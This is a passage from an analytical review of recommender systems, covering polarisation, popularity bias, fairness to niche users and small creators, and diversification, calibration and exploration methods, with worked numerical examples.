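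Critics can reply that Bruns sets the bar too high. Repetition can reinforce people's views even when they also see opposing ones, and the median Facebook user saw more than three times as much from like-minded sources as from the other side. Although they were a minority, about 48 million Americans got more than three-quarters of their Facebook content from sources that shared their politics, and Nyhan and colleagues call for more research on how this affects them.

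Bruns has a good answer to the first reply, because beliefs didn't change when Facebook cut like-minded content by a third. The results from X are harder to dismiss, because turning on the algorithm changed people's opinions without isolating them from the other side. Democrats even saw more conservative posts than before. Bruns therefore seems right that few people are politically isolated, but ranking can influence people's politics without isolating them.

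### What people learn to post

Experiments on individual users may also miss an effect that reaches everyone at once. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn which messages ranking helps to spread and post more of them. Over time, this changes the supply of posts that every feed draws on.

Suppose that 10% of political posts would be hostile if no platform ranked by engagement. After years of ranking, people have learned that hostility gets attention, and 15% of the posts they write are hostile. Ranking then favours these posts, so they make up 20% of a ranked feed. An experiment that moves some users to a chronological feed would reduce their share of hostile posts from 20% to 15%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The full effect of ranking would be 10 points, but the experiment would miss half of it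 because both groups read posts by people who had already learned that hostility gets attention.

This argument explains how small effects on individuals could exist alongside a large effect on public debate, but it comes from a commentary that does not measure how much the supply has changed. There is some evidence that people learn in this way. William Brady and colleagues found in 2021 that Twitter users who got more likes and reposts for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. But people would presumably respond to likes on a chronological feed too, so the finding does not show how much of the outrage is due to ranking. To measure that, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, such as all the users in some regions, and compare what people there went on to post.

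Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for all users, partly because users would then have a reason to write more constructive posts.

### A simulated platform

Outside researchers can't change the ranking for a whole platform, so some have built artificial platforms. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, one user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

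They measured political separation with the E–I index. If $E$ is the number of times users follow someone from another party and $I$ the number of times they follow someone from their own, then

$$\text{E–I index} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

In the simulation, 92% of the accounts people followed were on their own side. The index averaged −0.84, where −1 means everyone follows only their own side and 0 means they follow both sides equally. A tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

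Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts in chronological order | Attention much more equal, but partisan users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly less separation and less influence for partisan users, but attention slightly less equal |
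| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect, though users followed and reposted more |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect |

The fourth change reduced separation the most, but the index only rose to −0.74, so 87% of the accounts people followed were still on their own side. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic structure of social media. People repost what provokes them, reposts determine who others discover and follow, and the resulting network determines what everyone sees next.

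Larooij and Törnberg say that separation by party and inequality of followers arose in their simulation without any recommendation algorithm. Their results support this better for separation than for inequality. Half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts that the system had selected. When they replaced these with chronological posts, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. A coefficient of 0 means that everyone has the same number of followers, and 1 means that one person has them all. Ranking was therefore a major cause of the inequality. Separation hardly changed, which suggests that the simulated users would have sorted themselves by party anyway.

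They also say that their six changes are more extreme than a real platform would accept, and that the results therefore set an upper limit on what such changes could achieve. That limit is doubtful, because the four changes to ranking applied only to the half of the feed that came from accounts users didn't follow. A platform could change the other half too.

The biggest uncertainty is whether language models choose whom to follow as people do. A model told to play a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate partisan loyalty, which would make separation look harder to reduce than it is. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, but they may share the same bias. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) provides some support for the method. It simulated 13,835 users of X and found that adding verified news to their feeds increased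 engagement with news, as a comparable study with real people had. But people may react to a news story for many reasons besides party loyalty, so this agreement does not show that simulated partisans follow each other as real ones would.

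## Unequal effects on minority tastes and small creators

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, showing everyone the most popular posts made follower counts much more unequal. Recommender systems can widen the gap between popular and less popular musicians, sellers and publishers in the same way. They can also serve people with unusual tastes worse than other users, even when they rank items by the same rule for everyone.

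### How an early lead grows

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Suppose Amara and Ben each release a new podcast on the same app. The podcasts are equally good, and half of all listeners would play each one if the app showed it to them. The app estimates each podcast's chance of a play as (plays + 1) / (showings + 2), which starts at 1/2. It then shows each podcast to one listener. Amara's is played and Ben's is skipped, so the estimates become 2/3 for Amara's and 1/3 for Ben's.

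If the app always recommends the podcast with the higher estimate, it now recommends only Amara's. The estimate for her podcast will drift towards the true figure of 1/2, and the app will recommend Ben's again only if hers falls below 1/3, which has a probability of about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, the app never recommends Ben's podcast again, and after 1,000 more recommendations Amara has about 500 plays and Ben has none.

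A gentler rule would recommend the podcasts in proportion to their plays, starting each at one play. The first real play puts Amara ahead two to one. Ben's podcast still appears, but Amara can expect two-thirds of all later plays, however long the app runs.

Recommender systems also have more data about who likes popular items, and designers often make them less likely to recommend items with little data. In *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this using records of which books people had rated. They replaced the real ratings with random ones, so that readers liked popular books no more than obscure ones. The system predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. There was no notable popularity bias when the system needed only one similar reader to have rated a book, but bias appeared when it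 needed two, because obscure books seldom had two such readers.

### People with unusual tastes

An early study of how this affects different users was Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*. It used a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and counted a film as popular if it was among the 20% with the most ratings. "Niche" users were the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their histories, and "blockbuster-focused" users were the fifth with the largest. For each group, the researchers measured

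$$\Delta\text{GAP} = \frac{\text{GAP}_r - \text{GAP}_p}{\text{GAP}_p}$$

where $\text{GAP}_p$ is the average popularity of the films in the group's histories, $\text{GAP}_r$ is the average popularity of the films the system recommended to them, and a film's popularity is the share of all users who rated it. If those averages were 10% and 25% for niche users, $\Delta\text{GAP}$ would be 1.5, an increase of 150%.

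Niche users had the largest $\Delta\text{GAP}$ under every algorithm. They had also rated more films than other users, so the people who contributed the most data got the recommendations that fitted them least. However, the measure partly guarantees this result because it is relative to each group's starting average popularity, which is lower for niche users. If everyone received the same list, with an average of 25%, blockbuster-focused users who started at 20% would have an increase of only 25%, while niche users would have a larger one. Niche users had the largest $\Delta\text{GAP}$ even when the system picked films at random.

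Miscalibration is a different measure of fit. It is the gap between the mix of genres in a person's history and the mix in their recommendations. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, calculates it as

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c} p(c|u) \log \frac{p(c|u)}{q(c|u)}$$

where $p(c|u)$ is the share of genre $c$ in user $u$'s history and $q(c|u)$ is its share of the recommendations. Suppose Ruth's history is 70% comedy and 30% jazz. If her recommendations have the same mix, her miscalibration is zero. With natural logarithms, it is 0.15 if the recommendations are 90% comedy and 10% jazz, and 0.78 if they are 99% comedy and 1% jazz.

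Popularity bias could cause miscalibration if hits from popular genres displace items from the less popular genres a person likes. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) found that algorithms with more popularity bias also tended to be more miscalibrated. *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020) found the most miscalibration among the users least interested in popular items, but left open whether popularity bias was the cause.

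Kowald's summary of later experiments covers 3,000 users each from a music, a film and an anime site, divided into thirds by how much they favoured popular items. With matrix factorisation, miscalibration was 0.91 for the least mainstream anime fans and 0.63 for the most mainstream. For films the figures were 0.78 and 0.63, and for music 0.54 and 0.48. The least mainstream third also had the largest errors in predicted ratings on all three sites, but the differences were sometimes small. For films, the average error on a five-point scale was 0.75 points for the least mainstream third and 0.70 for the most mainstream.

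### Why replications disagreed

When other researchers repeated the 2019 film study with books, niche users again fared worst, but a repeat with music found no clear difference between groups. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, reran all three studies and traced the disagreement largely to how the researchers had tested the algorithms. In the music study, the algorithms could recommend only artists from the part of each person's listening history that the researchers had set aside for testing, so someone with eight such artists would get all eight from any algorithm.

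Under this restriction, every algorithm seemed to favour popular items. For one form of matrix factorisation on the film data, the correlation between a film's popularity and how often the system recommended it was 0.80, compared with −0.05 when the system could choose any film missing from the user's training record. At least one of the experiments behind Kowald's summary used the restricted test, so its miscalibration figures may not reflect what a real system would recommend.

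These are the results for six algorithms from the less restricted test, using 3,000 Last.fm listeners. Ranking quality runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when artists from a listener's test record appear near the top of the list.

| Algorithm | Change in popularity, niche listeners | Change in popularity, blockbuster-focused listeners | Ranking quality, niche | Ranking quality, blockbuster-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
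| BPR | +581% | +214% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| NeuMF | +383% | +138% | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| HPF | +120% | +87% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| VAECF | +119% | +133% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| WMF | −8% | −20% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| NMF | −79% | −91% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first four algorithms recommended artists much more popular than the ones people had played, and served niche listeners worse. NMF treated the groups alike only because its recommendations were nearly useless to both. WMF was reasonably accurate and slightly better for niche listeners. But a platform that chose WMF over VAECF to make results more equal would lower ranking quality for niche listeners from 0.45 to 0.31.

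WMF's apparent fairness also depends on how researchers define a niche listener. When they grouped people by how much their listening overlapped with that of a much larger population, WMF's ranking quality was 0.23 for the least mainstream group and 0.34 for the most mainstream.

*On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems* (Daniil, Slokom and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier work on random book ratings to three algorithms and three real datasets. Each algorithm had strong popularity bias under some settings and none under others, and each dataset produced bias in only some tests. A platform therefore can't assume that an algorithm that passed a test elsewhere will be fair to its own niche users.

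The newest results reverse the usual bias towards popular items. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, tested a model that predicts the next item in a sequence. If the model matched people's taste for popular items, half of the items in the average person's history would be less popular than the median recommendation. Only about 45% were on two sets of film ratings and one of beer reviews, so the recommendations were on average slightly too obscure. The match was good on records of places people had visited in Tokyo. Making everyone's recommendations less popular more than doubled the mismatch on two of the four datasets.

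These are averages over all users, and Schirmer and colleagues did not examine niche users separately. The recommendations also covered too narrow a range of popularity, so people who like very obscure items might still have received items too popular for them.

### Age, gender and activity

Researchers have also compared users by age and gender. *The demographics of cool* (2017) found that several collaborative filtering algorithms were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson report in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* that Ekstrand and colleagues found significant differences in how useful recommendations were to men and women on two datasets, and to different age groups on one.

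Even a system that is equally accurate for two groups can recommend different kinds of item to each, which may perpetuate stereotypes (*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, 2026). For example, a jobs site might predict men's and women's clicks equally well while showing mostly engineering jobs to men and mostly nursing jobs to women.

There is less evidence on whose feeds are narrowest. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) used test accounts with male or female profiles to collect 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political. Female accounts received more political content, on a broader range of issues, than male accounts, whose political recommendations put more emphasis on confrontational domestic issues. The accounts differed even when the researchers had not given them different political viewing histories. But the results cover only politics,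 and depend on how well the profiles represented real men and women.

In *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents*, younger simulated viewers tended to see less variety than older ones, and gender made little difference. All the differences were small, and those between age groups may reflect stereotypes in the language models used to simulate the viewers. Neither study is good evidence that recommenders narrow the feeds of young people or men more than those of other users.

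Findings on user activity seem to conflict, but both patterns are plausible because they concern different problems. Wang and colleagues found that less active users were among the most likely to fall into information cocoons, whereas the niche film viewers in the 2019 study were unusually active. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) likewise reports that many highly active users in standard datasets prefer niche items. Light viewers give the system little evidence of their other interests, while heavy viewers run out of popular titles and need recommendations from the rest of the catalogue.

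### Sharing exposure among creators

Creators depend on people seeing their work, and people pay most attention to the top of a list. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of an item $d_i$ as

$$\text{Exposure}(d_i \mid P) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P_{i,j}\, v_j$$

where $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that the system puts the item in position $j$, and $v_j$ is the attention that position receives. They set $v_j$ to $1/\log(1+j)$. With logarithms to base 2, first place receives 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. If Ruth's app always lists Amara's podcast first and Ben's second, their exposures are 1 and 0.63. If it tosses a coin for each listener, both get 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.82. Listeners lose nothing, because the podcasts are equally good.

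Small differences in quality can produce large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims imagine a site that ranks six job applicants by relevance, meaning the share of employers who would find them suitable. Three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The men take the top three places. The women's average relevance is only 4% lower than the men's, but their average exposure is 45% lower. (Singh and Joachims give 30%, which does not match their formula.)

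One remedy would be to give both groups the same average exposure by varying the order from one employer to the next. In a version of the example with slightly higher scores, this lowers the usefulness of the ranking to employers by just 0.4%. But the rule takes no account of relevance. If the women scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would cost employers more than a fifth of the ranking's usefulness. Another rule makes exposure proportional to average relevance:

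$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(G_0 \mid P)}{U(G_0)} = \frac{\text{Exposure}(G_1 \mid P)}{U(G_1)}$$

Here $U(G)$ is the average relevance of group $G$. This rule would give the women almost as much exposure as the men in the original example. In the version where few employers wanted the women, no ranking of all six applicants could satisfy the rule, because the women's average relevance is about 2.5% of the men's, while even the last three places receive about 55% as much attention as the first three. The rule applies only to group averages, so the third man could still have much less exposure than the first despite being nearly as suitable.

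Outsiders rarely have full records of what a real platform recommended, so it is hard to establish how much exposure small creators lose there. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of Twitter's recommender that found strong inequality in the visibility of users and their posts. In the Last.fm test, the most accurate algorithm, VAECF, recommended only 13% of the artists, even though the lists had room for every artist at least twice.

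Schirmer and colleagues point out that platforms typically pay creators according to how much people consume, so lost exposure means lost income. They add that popularity bias reinforces the underrepresentation of female artists. These are good reasons to expect harm to small artists, but they don't show how much income those artists lose. Academic tests may understate the problem, since *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) suggests that popularity may be even more unequal on real platforms than in the datasets researchers use.

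### Disadvantages that build up

Fairness tests usually examine recommendations at one moment, but recommendations change as people respond to them. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates this process for 50 rounds and compares eight personalised algorithms on film, music and product data. In each round, the system retrained and gave every user a list of 30 items. The user picked one at random and rated it, usually at about 4 out of 5, and the system added the rating to its data for the next round.

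In a simulation of the product site Epinions, 8,485 users each added one rating per round to a catalogue of 8,462 items. Random recommendations would have raised the average popularity of recommended items by about one rating per round. The algorithms raised it much faster. Since the users had no preference for the popular items on their lists, the excess came from the algorithms. Recommendations also concentrated on fewer items in nearly every case, consistent with the homogenisation that Chaney and colleagues found when systems kept retraining.

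On Epinions, the RP³β algorithm at first recommended many less popular items, but after a few rounds it moved increasingly towards popular ones. A single test at launch could therefore have misled a platform into adopting it to help small sellers. The simulation also measured whether a system was equally good at finding the popular and unpopular items in people's test records. By this standard, BPRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, could become less fair over time on the same data.

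More encouragingly, the researchers' main finding was that reordering the lists could reduce popularity bias. They tried two methods, one that promoted less popular items and another that matched each user's past mix of popular and unpopular ones. On MovieLens, both reduced the bias throughout the 50 rounds if the system weighted them heavily. On Epinions, where the data are sparser, they could have little effect. Holzleitner and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation, by Akpinar and colleagues, of a system that suggests contacts, as LinkedIn's does. Corrections made the system fairer overall, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

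The Klagenfurt simulation probably overstates how readily people accept poor recommendations. Its simulated users chose something from every list and nearly always rated it highly, so a popular item that didn't suit them got ratings as high as a good match. The simulation also added no new items during its 50 rounds, so the results cannot show how new creators would fare against established ones.

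### When fairness to creators and users conflict

Popularity is often a sign of quality, so showing less popular items more often can make recommendations less relevant. In the Klagenfurt simulation, the most accurate algorithms almost never recommended the least popular items on the main film and product datasets.

Fairness to creators may also fail to help users with minority tastes. Suppose an app gives ten recommendations to each of 100 listeners. Ninety want only pop and ten want only folk, and the catalogue has equal numbers of pop and folk acts. The app could fill the lists in three ways:

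| Each listener's list | Total places for folk acts | Suitable items per pop fan | Suitable items per folk fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from the genre they want | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine pop, one folk | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Five pop, five folk | 500 | 5 | 5 |

The first two kinds of list both give folk acts a tenth of all the places, in proportion to their audience. But folk fans get ten suitable items with the first kind and only one with the second. Equal exposure for the two genres gives folk acts five times as many places, yet half of what folk fans receive is still pop. A rule about total exposure therefore doesn't ensure that the right people see an item. Applying the proportional rule separately to each listener would produce the first kind of list, and the method of Singh and Joachims allows this.

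A system can also become more varied overall while treating its users less equally. Leonhardt and colleagues found that recommending a wider range of items across all users substantially increased the disparity between users, according to *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026).

Serving users better also doesn't necessarily help small creators. When Schirmer and colleagues adjusted recommendations to each person's taste for popular items, the mismatch between that taste and the recommendations fell by 4% to 16%, but the average popularity of the recommendations stayed about the same or rose slightly. Less popular creators as a group did not gain, though some of them may have.

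The two aims are easier to combine when the users a recommender serves badly are also a small creator's natural audience. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulation by Buhayh and colleagues in which people could switch from a general recommender to one specialising in a single niche genre. Both the people who liked niche items and the creators who supplied them benefited.

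## Diversifying, calibrating and exploring

Engineers can make a feed more varied without making the system plan further ahead. They can change how the system combines items into a list, or have it show some items whose appeal is still uncertain. Either way, the system sometimes passes over the item with the highest predicted engagement, so a platform has to decide how much engagement to risk.

### Two urns

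Instagram (2020) illustrated this choice with two urns. Each starts with one red marble for action films and one grey marble for comedies. At every step, a viewer draws a marble at random, watches a film of that genre and puts the marble back. The viewer then adds another marble, of the same colour in the "personalise" urn and of the other colour in the "balance" urn.

Someone who starts with an action film has a two-thirds chance of another under the first rule and a one-third chance under the second. Instagram expects the first rule to engage people heavily at first and bore them later. The second rule always drifts back to equal shares, which preserves variety, but Instagram expects it never to engage anyone much in the short run.

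Instagram overstates the danger when it says that the first urn eventually fills with one colour. The final share of red marbles is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One colour has a 20% chance of ending up with more than nine-tenths of the marbles, and there is a one-in-three chance that neither gets more than two-thirds. The urns also include no measure of enjoyment, so they can't be used to estimate how much variety reduces engagement.

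In a small case study, *WatchLens* (2026) measured how diversifying the suggestions beside a video affected engagement. One version took all the suggestions from the current video's category, and the other drew evenly on five categories. People watched for longer with the same-category lists. With the varied lists, they returned to the home feed more often but were about as likely to leave the platform.

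### Reranking a list

Many remedies leave the prediction model alone and reorder its results. A standard method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), comes from document search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, build a list one item at a time, each time choosing

$$\arg\max_{i \notin S}\Big[\lambda\, r_i - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S} \text{Sim}(i,j)\Big]$$

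In a recommender, $r_i$ is the item's predicted relevance to the user, $S$ is the set of items already on the list, and $\text{Sim}(i,j)$ measures how alike two items are. At $\lambda = 1$ the order does not change, and lower values give more weight to variety.

Suppose Ruth's podcast app has two comedy episodes and two history episodes to rank, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The comedy episodes have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the history episodes have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and any comedy episode has a similarity of 0.1 to any history episode.

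| Episode | Relevance | Score for second place | Score for third place | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite comedian, new | 0.9 | – | – | 1 |
| Favourite comedian, old | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 3 |
| Roman history | 0.6 | 0.25 | – | 2 |
| Greek history | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 4 |

The most relevant episode goes first because first place carries no penalty. For second place, the old comedy episode scores 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.05, and Roman history scores 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. Once Roman history is on Ruth's list, the score for Greek history drops from 0.20 to −0.15 because the two episodes are similar. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the app would keep the original order.

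The right $\lambda$ depends on what a person is doing. In a pilot study with five students, four chose MMR for a search task. They preferred MMR for finding their way around a subject and plain relevance for looking at closely related documents. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting with $\lambda$ at about 0.3 and raising it to about 0.7 once the searcher knows what matters.

MMR compares each candidate only with the most similar item already chosen. Suppose a list contains a comedy episode and a history episode with nothing in common, and the next candidate is a show that is half comedy and half history. It isn't very similar to either episode, so MMR penalises it only moderately, even though the two episodes together already cover everything it offers.

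A determinantal point process (DPP) avoids this by judging the list as a whole. Physicists first used the model for particles that repel one another. Picture each item as an arrow whose length is its relevance and whose direction represents its content. A list scores well if its arrows are long and span a large volume, which they cannot do if they point in similar directions. In the version used by Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, the probability of a list $Y$ is

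$$P(Y) \propto \Big(\prod_{i \in Y} r_i^2\Big)\det(M_Y)$$

where $M_Y$ is the table of similarities between the items on the list. Its determinant, $\det(M_Y)$, shrinks towards zero as the items become redundant. For two items it equals one minus the square of their similarity. Ruth's two comedy episodes therefore score 0.9² × 0.8² × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.10, while the new comedy episode and Roman history score 0.9² × 0.6² × (1 − 0.1²), or about 0.29. The mixed pair is about three times as likely. If the comic history show lay exactly halfway between comedy and history, adding it to one of each would bring the score to zero.

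Finding the best list exactly is NP-hard, but Chen and colleagues made a common approximation about 100 times faster. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) applied the model at YouTube in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) worked on broadening the tastes of users of pass Culture, a French cultural scheme, in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*. They still describe diversifying without hurting core business metrics as a significant challenge for the industry.

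### Calibrating to a person's interests

A varied list may still contain the wrong amount of each subject. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) imagines someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A system given only those proportions would predict this person's choices best by recommending nothing but romance. It would be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it picked genres at random in proportion to the person's history.

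Knowing more about individual films may not make the recommendations more varied. In a large set of MovieLens ratings, viewers were about 2.1 times as likely to choose the top film in a genre as the tenth. The person in the example is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action. The tenth romance is therefore a more likely choice than the top action film, and the ten most likely choices are all romances.

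Steck's remedy is to choose the list $I$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\, s(I) - \lambda\, KL\big(p \,\|\, q(I)\big)$$

Here $s(I)$ is the list's total predicted score, and the second term is the miscalibration measure that Kowald used, with $p$ for the person's past mix of genres and $q$ for the list's. A higher $\lambda$ now means more calibration. Steck tested this on about 10 million film choices by 140,000 people, measuring how many of the choices held back for testing appeared on each person's list:

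| $\lambda$ | Choices found, 10-film list | Miscalibration, 10-film list | Choices found, 50-film list | Miscalibration, 50-film list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 0.677 | 46.4% | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 0.274 | 46.4% | 0.141 |
| 0.95 | 12.1% | 0.065 | 45.3% | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.054 | 41.7% | 0.009 |

Moderate calibration removed more than half of the mismatch in the short list and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Stronger calibration lowered accuracy considerably in the short list but only slightly in the long list, which has room for smaller interests. Steck therefore suggests calibrating lightly at the top of a list and more strongly further down.

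Even this loss of accuracy may partly reflect how researchers measure it. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, point out that standard measures ignore how few of the items on a list people consume. Suppose Ruth wants comedy on 70% of evenings and jazz on the rest, and plays one episode each evening. A list of ten comedy episodes contains an average of 7 that suit her. A list of nine comedy episodes and one jazz episode contains an average of 6.6, so it scores lower. But the mixed list always includes something she wants, while the all-comedy list has nothing she wants on 30% of evenings.

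Platforms can also calibrate for popularity instead of genre. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a field study at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2, this addressed popularity bias while maintaining users' interest and engagement.

Calibration reproduces a person's past mix of genres, so it can keep them in a filter bubble, as Steck acknowledges. If Ruth's app dropped history after she skipped it twice, her record contains no history, so a calibrated list won't include any. Steck addresses this by blending each person's past mix with a general one. If Ruth's record is 70% comedy and 30% jazz, and the app has ten genres, giving an even mix one-fifth of the weight would reserve 2% of her recommendations for each of the eight genres she has never played. The app would still need a way to choose which history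 episode to recommend.

### Three ways to explore

The simplest way to explore is to fill a small share of recommendation slots at random. This gives every item a chance of being shown and produces data that the system's own rankings have not distorted, but most random items will suit the user badly.

Uncertainty-based exploration favours items on which the system has little data. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of Thompson sampling at Google that ranks each video by a score drawn at random from its plausible range. Suppose Ruth's app estimates that she has a 50% chance of finishing a comedy episode and a 40% chance of finishing a science episode. If both estimates have a standard error of 2 percentage points, the comedy episode almost always ranks higher. If the science episode is new and its standard error is 15 points, it ranks higher about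 a quarter of the time. As data come in, its range narrows, and the episode keeps appearing only if people like it.

In Google's system, uncertainty was highest for new and less popular videos, and hardly depended on how active a user was. The method therefore helps these videos reach viewers, and any broadening of a person's interests is a by-product.

Curiosity-based exploration starts from what the user does not know. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, Li and Tuzhilin define the curiosity that an item arouses as

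$$C = f \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(g - \tau(1-f)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The gap $g$ is the distance between the item and what the person has watched. The context $f$, from 0 to 1, is how much they have watched that is close to the item. Curiosity peaks at a gap of $\tau(1-f)$, where $\tau$ is the size of gap they have recently grown used to, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly curiosity fades on either side of that peak. With $\tau = 4$, a person who knows a subject moderately well ($f = 0.5$) is most curious at a gap of 2, and an expert ($f = 0.8$) at a gap of 0.8. A film scholar may want to compare how two directors shot the same scene, while a newcomer would need a much bigger difference to notice anything worth knowing.

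When $f$ is zero, curiosity is also zero, regardless of the gap. Someone who has never heard anything like jazz would get no push towards it, so this method seems better at extending interests than at starting them.

The measure's advantage over older ones is also uncertain. In a survey of 283 people rating film suggestions, its correlation with reported curiosity was 0.64 when researchers assigned the gap sizes in advance and 0.60 when a model calculated them, as a platform would have to do. Three existing measures, based on surprise and variety-seeking, had correlations between 0.59 and 0.61.

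### Live experiments

Li and Tuzhilin's live trial took place in 2021, although the paper appeared in 2026. For a month, a large Asian video platform randomly divided 516,201 users between its existing system and one that added curiosity to the same relevance scores. The system with curiosity produced 2.75 more clicks and 1.97 more completed views per 100 recommendations, and 0.71 more minutes of viewing per recommendation. The increase in viewing time is surprisingly large, since videos averaged about three minutes and two more completed views per 100 recommendations would add only about 0.06 minutes per recommendation.

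The live trial showed that curiosity is good for engagement, but it did not measure whether people watched a wider range of videos. The researchers tested variety only on stored data, where their lists were more varied than those from MMR or a DPP.

Ordinary A/B tests can also underestimate the benefit of exploration, because both groups of users share one catalogue. If exploration in one group uncovers a hit, the other group soon sees it too, and the difference between them disappears. Su and colleagues solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that 5% of users explored 5% of the catalogue.

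One group's feed reserved places for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these places and had to compete with all other videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos went on to reach 10,000 positive responses than in the comparison group, with similar increases at one million and ten million. Reserving places for exploration had revealed videos of lasting appeal that the ordinary system would have missed.

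To find out whether a larger pool of successful videos benefits users, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some people for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, estimated using a model that predicts survey answers, fell, and the loss grew over time. The researchers infer that enlarging the pool would have the opposite effect. That is plausible, but the hidden videos included established favourites, and losing those may affect users more than gaining new videos would.

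A six-week test of Google's uncertainty-based ranking gave more direct evidence. People responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

More recent tests have found smaller gains. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, had a language model summarise people's viewing on a video platform and suggest related interests they had not yet tried. After more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with were each 0.04% higher. *ConAlign* (2026) reports more variety and 0.069% more daily users on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, with no loss of short-term engagement. *NEXT* (2026) added a source of less obvious follow-up videos to a platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown rose by 0.51%.

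These tests did not show the loss of engagement that Instagram's balancing urn suggests. But the changes were mild, and companies choose which tests to publish. A platform that widened its feeds substantially might still lose some engagement.

### Where these remedies fail

Variety within a list does not prevent repetition from one day to the next. Suppose Ruth's app offers her the same comedian, historian, jazz presenter and cook every morning. Each list is varied, but she could be bored with all four by the second week. MMR and DPPs normally compare an item only with others on the same list. Chen and colleagues describe a faster version that requires variety only among neighbouring items, so a subject can return a few places later in the same list. To reduce repetition between days, a recommender could also compare candidates with the past week's recommendations, or wait until a learned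 boredom threshold has passed before repeating a subject.

Calibration depends on how the platform labels its items. A list with the right share of comedy might still contain only one comedian. Chen and colleagues warn that category labels can be missing or unreliable, and their method can instead work out similarity from the items' attributes or from who consumed them. Language models can also describe interests too broadly. When Google's researchers gave one a plain sequence of video titles, it summarised a viewer's interest as "bengali tv shows", but it named individual series when they grouped the titles first.

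People also differ in how much novelty they want. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, say that a user $u$ has reached "exploration saturation" when more exploration $E$ no longer raises the expected benefit $U$:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[U_u \mid E_u = E]}{\partial E} \le 0$$

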